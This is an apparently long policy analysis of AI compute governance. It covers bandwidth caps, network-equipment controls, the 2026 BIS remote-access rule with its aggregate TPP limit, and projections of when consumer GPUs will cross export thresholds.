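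Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for the proposal. A group of chips that generates attempts sends out text and occasionally receives new weights, so its traffic looks much like that of a service. At 10 MB/s, a 70-billion-parameter model arrives in about four hours at 16 bits per parameter, or about one hour at 4 bits. Asynchronous reinforcement learning can tolerate such delays if each update takes long enough. In INTELLECT-2, the nodes that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as the training nodes, so a site that followed the cap could have done four-fifths of that run's work. Inspectors would also have to supervise each loading of new weights, which is feasible if an ordinary service changes its models only every few weeks.

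A cap has one clear advantage over software that looks for signs of training, because it counts the total data moved regardless of when it moves. Ansari reports that classifiers using measurements such as power use, network bandwidth and memory bandwidth have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Researchers haven't tested them systematically against operators who try to disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a run spans several providers. Kryś and colleagues note that a developer can delay synchronization to hide its regular pattern.

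### Switches, network cards and optical modules

A government could instead restrict the equipment that joins chips into clusters. NVIDIA makes InfiniBand switches and network cards. Companies such as Cisco and Arista build Ethernet switches, many of which contain chips made by Broadcom or Marvell. Optical modules turn electrical signals into light for longer cables, and the Chinese companies InnoLight and Eoptolink are among their largest suppliers.

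A broad US control on optical modules is unpromising because China supplies them to American datacenters. The signal-processing chips that Marvell and Broadcom make for many of these modules would be easier to control, but some newer designs omit them. Huawei's CloudMatrix, which connects 384 accelerators, suggests that Chinese companies can also build fast networks. Controls on HBM offer more leverage because China still can't make it in volume.

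Existing controls on network equipment leave out most of what an AI cluster uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls, lists equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers over links faster than 2 GB/s each way. But the entry exempts network access controllers, which include ordinary network cards. DeepSeek's H800 cluster had a 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) InfiniBand card for every chip.

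A stricter speed limit on each device would be easy to work around by combining slower links. Ten 40 Gb/s links carry as much data as one 400 Gb/s link, though they need more cables and switch ports. Ordinary datacenters also buy the fastest equipment for cloud storage, video and web services, so a regulator couldn't infer from an order for 400 Gb/s cards that the buyer was training AI.

The line is becoming harder to draw as AI companies connect more sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a third kind of network, "scale-across", that joins buildings, campuses or regions when one site lacks enough power, cooling or space. Google introduced a design called Virgo for this purpose in 2026, and Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switch chips and optical links. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin,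 2026) reports on a commercial service that presents two datacenters 83 km apart as one GPU cluster, connected by 12 strands of fibre leased from the telecoms company Zayo.

Light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to cross those 83 km. That delay hardly matters for one gradient exchange per step, but tensor parallelism over the same distance would add at least 0.13 seconds per microbatch in an 80-layer model. The operator therefore needs fast links inside each building but can use telecoms equipment between buildings.

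Scale-up links would be a better target than cluster networks. NVLink switches have almost no use outside AI and scientific computing, and only NVIDIA makes them. But NVIDIA sells them mostly in servers and racks with its accelerators, which are already controlled, so a separate rule on the switches would mainly affect spare parts and systems built around other companies' chips.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects more broadly that AI is a set of applications of ordinary distributed computing, so governing it as a separate technology would mean controlling chips, networks, software and data that people use for everything else. Supporters of compute governance reply, in Ansari's summary, that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable because large training runs need conspicuous amounts of electricity, governments can restrict access to advanced chips,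 and regulators can count calculations. This reply is convincing for accelerators and HBM, which have few makers and specialized buyers, but much weaker for switches and optical modules, where Mueller's description fits the market well.

### Counting arithmetic across linked sites

An earlier US rule also defined clusters partly by their networks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on clusters within a single datacenter that had more than 10²⁰ operations per second of computing capacity and networking faster than 100 Gb/s. Reaching that capacity would take about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Nobody would build a cluster that large with slower networking, so the networking condition exempted few, if any, clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

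BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since November 19, covers arithmetic performance but not the speed of the links between chips. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't import. BIS had not previously restricted such rentals. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces that position to a 2009 opinion that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud.

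Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a datacenter that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers datacenters anywhere in the world but excludes HBM sold separately.

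The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. It also equals 333 B200s or 85 Rubin chips, so one 72-chip Rubin rack falls below the limit but two exceed it. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens in about 23 days, but would take more than two years to perform the computation used to train GPT-4. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have counted as 32 million TPP.

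Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among sites that work together, because the rule counts "linked data centers" as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", and says that a digital connection is enough. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes separate sites that operate as a single pooled resource. In both accounts, whether sites are linked depends on how they operate, and there is no minimum bandwidth that operators could stay below. The two WhiteFibre sites would clearly count as linked.

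Low-communication training is a harder case. Two sites that exchange compressed updates every half hour share a training run, but their operators might argue that they don't balance workloads. Morrison Foerster's wording joins the three activities with "and", while A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says sites count if they share workloads "or" balance resources. The second reading would cover the training run, but also many ordinary cloud networks. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how BIS adds up linked sites before BIS settles the rule.

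A customer could also create the link without the providers' help. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and joins them through low-communication training. Each provider supplies about 11 million TPP, just under the limit, but the customer has more than nine times the limit in total. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and say that providers would struggle to detect it without sharing information. The ten sites may well be "linked" under the rule, but a supplier needs a licence only if it knows they are linked.

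BIS tries to make it harder for suppliers to claim ignorance. They must obtain information about how a foreign datacenter checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. Holland & Knight says that if the datacenter refuses, BIS will presume the supplier knew, while National Law Review (2026) describes the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before proceeding. The rule also applies when a datacenter changes customers after delivery, and when a company outside China trains models for a Chinese company.

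The rule doesn't distinguish training from serving. BIS says it wants to deny computing power that could be used for "training or running" advanced models, so it doesn't need the traffic measurements that a bandwidth cap would require. The rule's main use-based exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users. According to A&O Shearman, a system that generates text, images, audio, video or software can't qualify.

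Counting chips still depends on honest records. At about 700 watts each, 750 H100s draw only about half a megawatt, which a large datacenter could easily hide in its electricity use. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses for billing, and Ansari rates monitoring based on those records as currently deployable. But each company's records cover only its own systems. Identity checks on customers, which he rates as near-term, have the same weakness, because a customer that one provider rejects can split its work among others.

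## How soon consumer products reach each kind of limit

The limit of 12 million aggregate TPP in the November 2026 rule equals about 1,790 RTX 5090s today. If gaming cards keep gaining 28% a year in arithmetic throughput, it will equal about 44 top gaming cards in 2040. According to Premise 5, any fixed limit becomes outdated, but limits on memory and links do so more slowly than limits on arithmetic. For memory bandwidth, this held from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090 overall, but not in the latest product generation alone. So far, how soon consumer products reach a limit has depended more on how high regulators set it than on which quantity it restricts.

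### Years until each limit is crossed

If the best consumer product stands at p, the limit at L, and products improve by a factor of g each year, consumer products reach the limit after

years = ln(L/p) / ln(g).

The RTX 5090, for example, has 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The January 2026 limit is 6,500 GB/s, 3.6 times as much. At 13% growth a year, closing that gap would take about 10.5 years (ln(3.63)/ln(1.13)).

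The table gives each product's level as a share of the limit in brackets. Years count from January 2025, when the RTX 5090 went on sale.

| Limit | Best consumer product when set | Best in late 2026 | Years, slow growth | Years, fast growth | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 TPP (2022) | RTX 4090: 5,285 (1.10) | RTX 5090: 6,704 (1.40) | – | – | October 2022 |
| 21,000 TPP (2026) | RTX 5090: 6,704 (0.32) | the same | 4.6 at 28% | 3.8 at 35% | 2028–2029 |
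| 600 GB/s of links (2022) | RTX 3090: 176 (0.29) | RTX 5090: 128 (0.21) | 13.6 at 12% | 5.1 at 35% | 2030–2038 |
| 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth (reported, 2025) | RTX 5090: 1,792 (1.28) | the same | – | – | January 2025 |
| 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth (2026) | RTX 5090: 1,792 (0.28) | the same | 10.5 at 13% | 6.8 at 21% | 2031–2035 |
| 2 GB/s per mm² of memory package (2024) | GDDR6X: 0.55 (0.27) | GDDR7: 0.71 (0.36) | 10.8 at 10% | 6.6 at 17% | 2031–2035 |

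The growth rates for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links come from the trends described earlier. Each link figure is the total for all of a card's connections, as in the 2022 rule, so the RTX 3090's figure includes both NVLink and PCI Express.

The density figures use the fastest memory in current gaming cards, the GDDR7 on the RTX 5080. Each chip has 32 data lines at 30 gigabits per second, for a total of 120 GB/s. If the package measures 12 by 14 millimetres, the usual size for the previous generation, its density is

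120 / 168 ≈ 0.71 GB/s per square millimetre.

A package of that size would need 84 gigabits per second on every line to reach 2. The GDDR7 standard allows up to 48, so gaming-card memory probably can't cross this limit until a new generation arrives. The slow growth rate is the increase in line speed since the RTX 3090, and the fast rate is the increase since AMD's 2013 R9 290X.

Phone memory could reach the limit sooner. Samsung's planned stacked memory for phones has a target speed of just over 200 GB/s, which would exceed the limit if the package were smaller than about 100 square millimetres.

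Phones and laptops are much further from the limits on whole chips. Even the 1,400 GB/s limit is ten times the memory bandwidth of an ordinary laptop. If their memory bandwidth grew at the same rates as that of graphics cards, a laptop would take 12 to 19 years to reach that limit and a flagship phone 16 to 25.

### Arithmetic compared with memory and links

The January 2026 rule offers a fairly direct test of premise 5 because BIS set both limits at about the same distance above gaming cards. The TPP limit of 21,000 is 3.1 times the RTX 5090's level, and the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s is 3.6 times its level. Gaming cards are projected to reach the TPP limit in 2028 or 2029 and the memory bandwidth limit two to seven years later, mostly because memory bandwidth grows more slowly. If both limits were exactly 3.1 times the card's level, memory bandwidth would still take 6 to 9 years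 to reach its limit, compared with about 4 or 5 for TPP.

The result depends heavily on the years used to measure growth. From the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, memory bandwidth rose by 78% and TPP by 27%. If those rates continued, gaming cards would cross the memory limit in about 5 years and the arithmetic limit in about 11, the opposite of what premise 5 states. This is weak evidence because it covers a single generation, which happened to include the move from GDDR6X to GDDR7. The longer comparison covers only two generations, so it isn't strong evidence either.

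New products could also depart from any smooth trend. A gaming card with three HBM4 stacks at Rubin's speed would have 7,200 GB/s of memory bandwidth and cross the 2026 memory limit at launch. A new 2-bit number format could raise or lower TPP, depending on how fast a chip ran it.

The range of possible dates is widest for links because their speed depends mostly on what NVIDIA chooses to sell. The top gaming card is further from 600 GB/s now than in 2022 because NVIDIA removed NVLink. If NVIDIA restored it at the speed of its datacenter accelerators, a gaming card would cross the limit immediately. The date also depends on the definition of interconnect bandwidth. The two halves of Apple's M3 Ultra exchange data at more than 2,500 GB/s, but the Bureau of Industry and Security left connections inside a package out of its 2026 definition. If it had counted them, a desktop computer would already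 exceed 600 GB/s.

Consumer products had already passed some limits when they were set. In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also created a lower category for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or have links of at least 150 GB/s. These chips need a licence for countries such as Iran and North Korea. Many phones already exceeded the arithmetic threshold that year. The RTX 5090 exceeds it about 210 times over, but its PCI Express connection, at 128 GB/s, is just below the link threshold. A year later, BIS called these chips "low-level items" and made them eligible for an existing licence exception for consumer communications devices.

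### Gaming cards that crossed a limit

The RTX 4090 went on sale on October 12, 2022, nine days before the new chip controls took effect. Its TPP of 5,285 was 10% above the limit, but it needed no licence because its PCI Express slot carried only 64 GB/s. For a year, the link threshold kept gaming cards out of a rule aimed at datacenter chips.

That protection ended in October 2023, when BIS dropped the link threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the change brought high-performing gaming chips under the controls. NVIDIA named the RTX 4090 among the affected products in an investor filing quoted in TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China*.

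A week later, NVIDIA wrote in a second filing that the government had made the rules effective immediately. This filing, unlike the first, didn't list the RTX 4090, which caused some confusion. The rule's exemption covers only non-datacenter chips with a TPP below 4,800, but TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban* suggested that the card might be exempt because it was made for gaming. For faster chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered a licence exception if the exporter had a written purchase order and notified BIS before the first shipment to China. BIS then had 25 days to refuse.

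NVIDIA instead designed slower cards for the Chinese market. The TPP figures below for these cards are estimates based on their core counts and advertised AI speeds.

| Card | Change from the full version | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | – | 5,285 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090D | 11% fewer cores | 4,707 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | – | 6,704 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090D | AI speed cut by 29% | 4,750 | 1,792 |
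| RTX 5090D V2 | the same cut, and a quarter less memory and bandwidth | 4,750 | 1,344 |

PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* confirms that the RTX 4090D is below the export limit of 4,800. The RTX 5090D is only 1% below that limit. Notebookcheck notes that the RTX 5090D kept all of the RTX 5090's cores, so NVIDIA had found a way to slow AI work without slowing games.

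The RTX 5090D complied with the arithmetic limit but disappeared from Chinese shops in 2025. Overclock3D's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 Leaks* attributes this to new US restrictions and reports that the card's replacement would differ only in its memory. This suggests that the US government applied its unpublished memory limit of April 2025 to gaming cards too.

Intel notified customers that the limit was 1,400 GB/s, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025). The investment bank Jefferies estimated it at 1,700 to 1,800 GB/s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to launch cheaper AI chip for China* (2025).

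The design of the RTX 5090D V2 fits a cap of 1,400 GB/s better than one of 1,800. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*, the card uses 12 memory chips instead of 16. Each supplies 112 GB/s, so 12 chips give 1,344 GB/s, and a thirteenth would have raised the total to 1,456, above the lower cap. A cap of 1,800 GB/s would have allowed the original RTX 5090D, and NVIDIA would have had no reason to change it.

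The cut had little effect on gaming performance, with the V2 coming within about 2% of the RTX 5090D in some early tests, according to 3DTested's *Early RTX 5090D V2 benchmarks*. Its top speed for generating text falls by a quarter, from 111 to 83 tokens per second with the 30-billion-parameter model used earlier. Holding a training run for a 70-billion-parameter model also takes 47 cards instead of 35. A memory limit can therefore make a gaming card somewhat worse for AI without making it much worse for games, but these reductions are too small to stop a determined buyer.

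### A gaming card in 2040

Suppose that a gaming card in 2040 has the arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth of a B200, but its owner can connect it to other people's cards only over a 60 Mb/s home upload connection. The assumption about the card is cautious, because at the growth rates above, gaming cards reach the B200's 16-bit arithmetic throughput in 2033 or 2034 and its memory bandwidth between 2032 and 2037.

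| Limit | Level of the 2040 card | Whether the limit catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or 21,000 TPP | 36,000 | yes |
| 1,400 or 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | 8,000 | yes |
| 600 GB/s of links | about 700, if PCI Express grows 12% a year | yes |
| 12 million aggregate TPP | 36,000 | only in groups of 334 or more |
| A limit set at a multiple of the best gaming cards | the reference level | no |

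The link limit catches the card because its PCI Express slot carries 700 GB/s, but that slot connects the card only to the rest of its own computer. This is a poor reason to include it, since a limit on a chip's ports doesn't measure how fast the computer can reach the next one. To exempt the card, a regulator would have to measure the connection between computers, which depends on the site, not the chip.

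The number of memory packages would determine whether the card's memory exceeded the 2024 density limit. With 16 packages the size of today's, each would have to supply 500 GB/s, or 3 GB/s per square millimetre, which is above the limit. With 32, the density would fall to 1.5 GB/s per square millimetre, which is below it. BIS applies this limit to memory sold separately, so it would affect a Chinese factory that wanted to build the card more than a shop that sold it.

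Whether a limit should cover the card depends on the control's purpose. If the aim is to slow frontier training, a single card hardly matters. Running at 40% of its peak, it would do about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so it would need about 700 years to repeat GPT-4's training.

Frontier training would also have grown a great deal by then. The run for Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured in accelerator speed and price imply about 41% more arithmetic per dollar each year. Even if developers never spent more on a run than Grok 4's cost, that would allow a run about 150 times as large by 2040, or 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

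If training compute instead kept growing fivefold a year until 2030, and only chips improved afterward, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than 40,000 times Grok 4's. Fivefold growth until 2040 would give nearly 10³⁷ FLOP, which is far beyond the latency wall described earlier and more than any plausible budget could pay for.

Matching even the smallest of these 2040 runs in 100 days would take about nine million of the gaming cards, assuming they ran at 40% of their peak and lost no time to slow connections. Matching the middle estimate would take nearly three billion. Unless home connections or training methods improve, the connection would also limit these cards more than it limits an RTX 5090. In the time needed to upload the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model, the 2040 card could process about 79 million tokens, compared with 7.4 million for the RTX 5090.

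A control on frontier training should therefore exempt a gaming card in a home but cover a warehouse where thousands of them share a fast network. Of the limits in the table, only the aggregate limit separates these two cases, and only if it counts gaming cards. It becomes outdated as quickly as any other limit on arithmetic, so a regulator would have to raise it over time to avoid covering schools and small businesses.

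The answer changes if a government wants to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach, regardless of where the frontier is. About 2,600 of these cards working together efficiently could do GPT-4's training computation in 100 days, and 64,000 could do Grok 4's. A single card could generate text with a 30-billion-parameter model at up to 494 tokens per second. Arithmetic and memory limits would cover such a card, but enforcing them would mean licensing a mass-market product when people already owned millions of them. A link limit would not stop someone who only wanted to run a model.

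### Limits that rise with consumer products

A regulator could set the limit relative to the best gaming card, say at three times its level, and update it every year. Ordinary buyers would never need a licence, and manufacturers could plan ahead. CSIS lists "overreliance on static criteria" among the faults of the 2022 rule. A moving limit would partly correct that, though designers could still build chips just below the current limit.

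Governments have long adjusted such limits, usually late. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as too powerful to export to dozens of countries, and the US government soon raised the limit. An older control on the combined speed of a computer's processors was set at 29 weighted teraFLOPS in 2023, and a company commenting on the chip rules noted that it was about to rise to 70. BIS has also tried raising limits on a fixed schedule, as with the transistor limits in its 2025 rule for contract manufacturers.

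The main objection to a moving limit is that it eventually allows any given chip to be exported. If TPP in gaming cards grows 28% a year, the best card in 2040 will have a TPP of about 270,000. A limit at three times that level would be about 820,000, nearly six times Rubin's, and every accelerator sold today would be freely exportable by then. This is acceptable if a government wants its rivals to stay some distance behind, because its own developers would have moved on to newer hardware, but the policy fails if the government believes a certain amount of computing power is dangerous in itself.

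The US government has rejected the first of these aims before. A comment that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in 2023 quotes Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, as saying that the old "sliding scale" of staying "only a couple of generations ahead" no longer suited the times. BIS replied that it would review its thresholds regularly but didn't promise to raise them.

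Sellers could also push a moving limit upward. If the best gaming card set the limit, NVIDIA could sell a few thousand very expensive cards with HBM to enthusiasts and could then export far more accelerators. Basing the limit on cards that sell in large numbers below a certain price would prevent this, but the regulator would need reliable sales data and would still have to decide which products count as consumer products.

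### The "designed or marketed" test

BIS already separates the two markets by asking whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The chip controls don't apply to a chip that is neither designed nor marketed for that use and has a TPP below 4,800. BIS said it added this test so that the lower thresholds of 2023 would not cover more and more non-datacenter chips as those chips improved.

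The test can lead to different rules for very similar hardware. NVIDIA's L40 datacenter card uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090 but runs slower, with a TPP of about 2,900. NVIDIA listed it among the products that the 2023 rule covered. The RTX 4090D is much faster, with a TPP of 4,707, and needs no licence. Its performance density is about 7.7, so it would have been in the strictest category if NVIDIA had designed or marketed it for datacenters.

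IAPS would keep this test until someone writes a technical definition that chip designers can't exploit. The test reflects differences that performance figures don't measure, such as cooling, drivers, warranties and sales channels. It also covers any chip designed or marketed for datacenters, so a company can't exempt a chip designed for datacenters by advertising it to gamers.

But the test depends on the seller's product, not on how the buyer uses it. Some Chinese datacenters have reportedly used gaming cards for AI, and the Tsinghua group trained a language model on them. Some products are also hard to classify. NVIDIA sells the RTX PRO 6000 in both workstation and server versions, and it markets DGX Spark as a desktop AI computer. The test would also weaken if NVIDIA came to depend on gaming cards for its sales to Chinese AI companies.

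IAPS proposes that BIS refuse the licence exception for gaming cards that are highly suitable for large AI workloads and for any shipment to a company on its restricted lists. BIS would also require exporters to investigate their customers. These measures work only on cards that need the exception, which are those with a TPP of at least 4,800. The RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D V2 are below that level, so to restrict them BIS would have to send letters to individual companies, as it did in April 2025, or extend the rule.

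IAPS asks manufacturers to make gaming cards more clearly different from datacenter products, so that a technical definition is easier to write. The best features for such a definition would be ones that AI training needs and games don't. Fast links to other computers are a good candidate for gaming cards, which have no network port, but a worse one for desktop AI computers, since DGX Spark already has a 200 Gb/s port.
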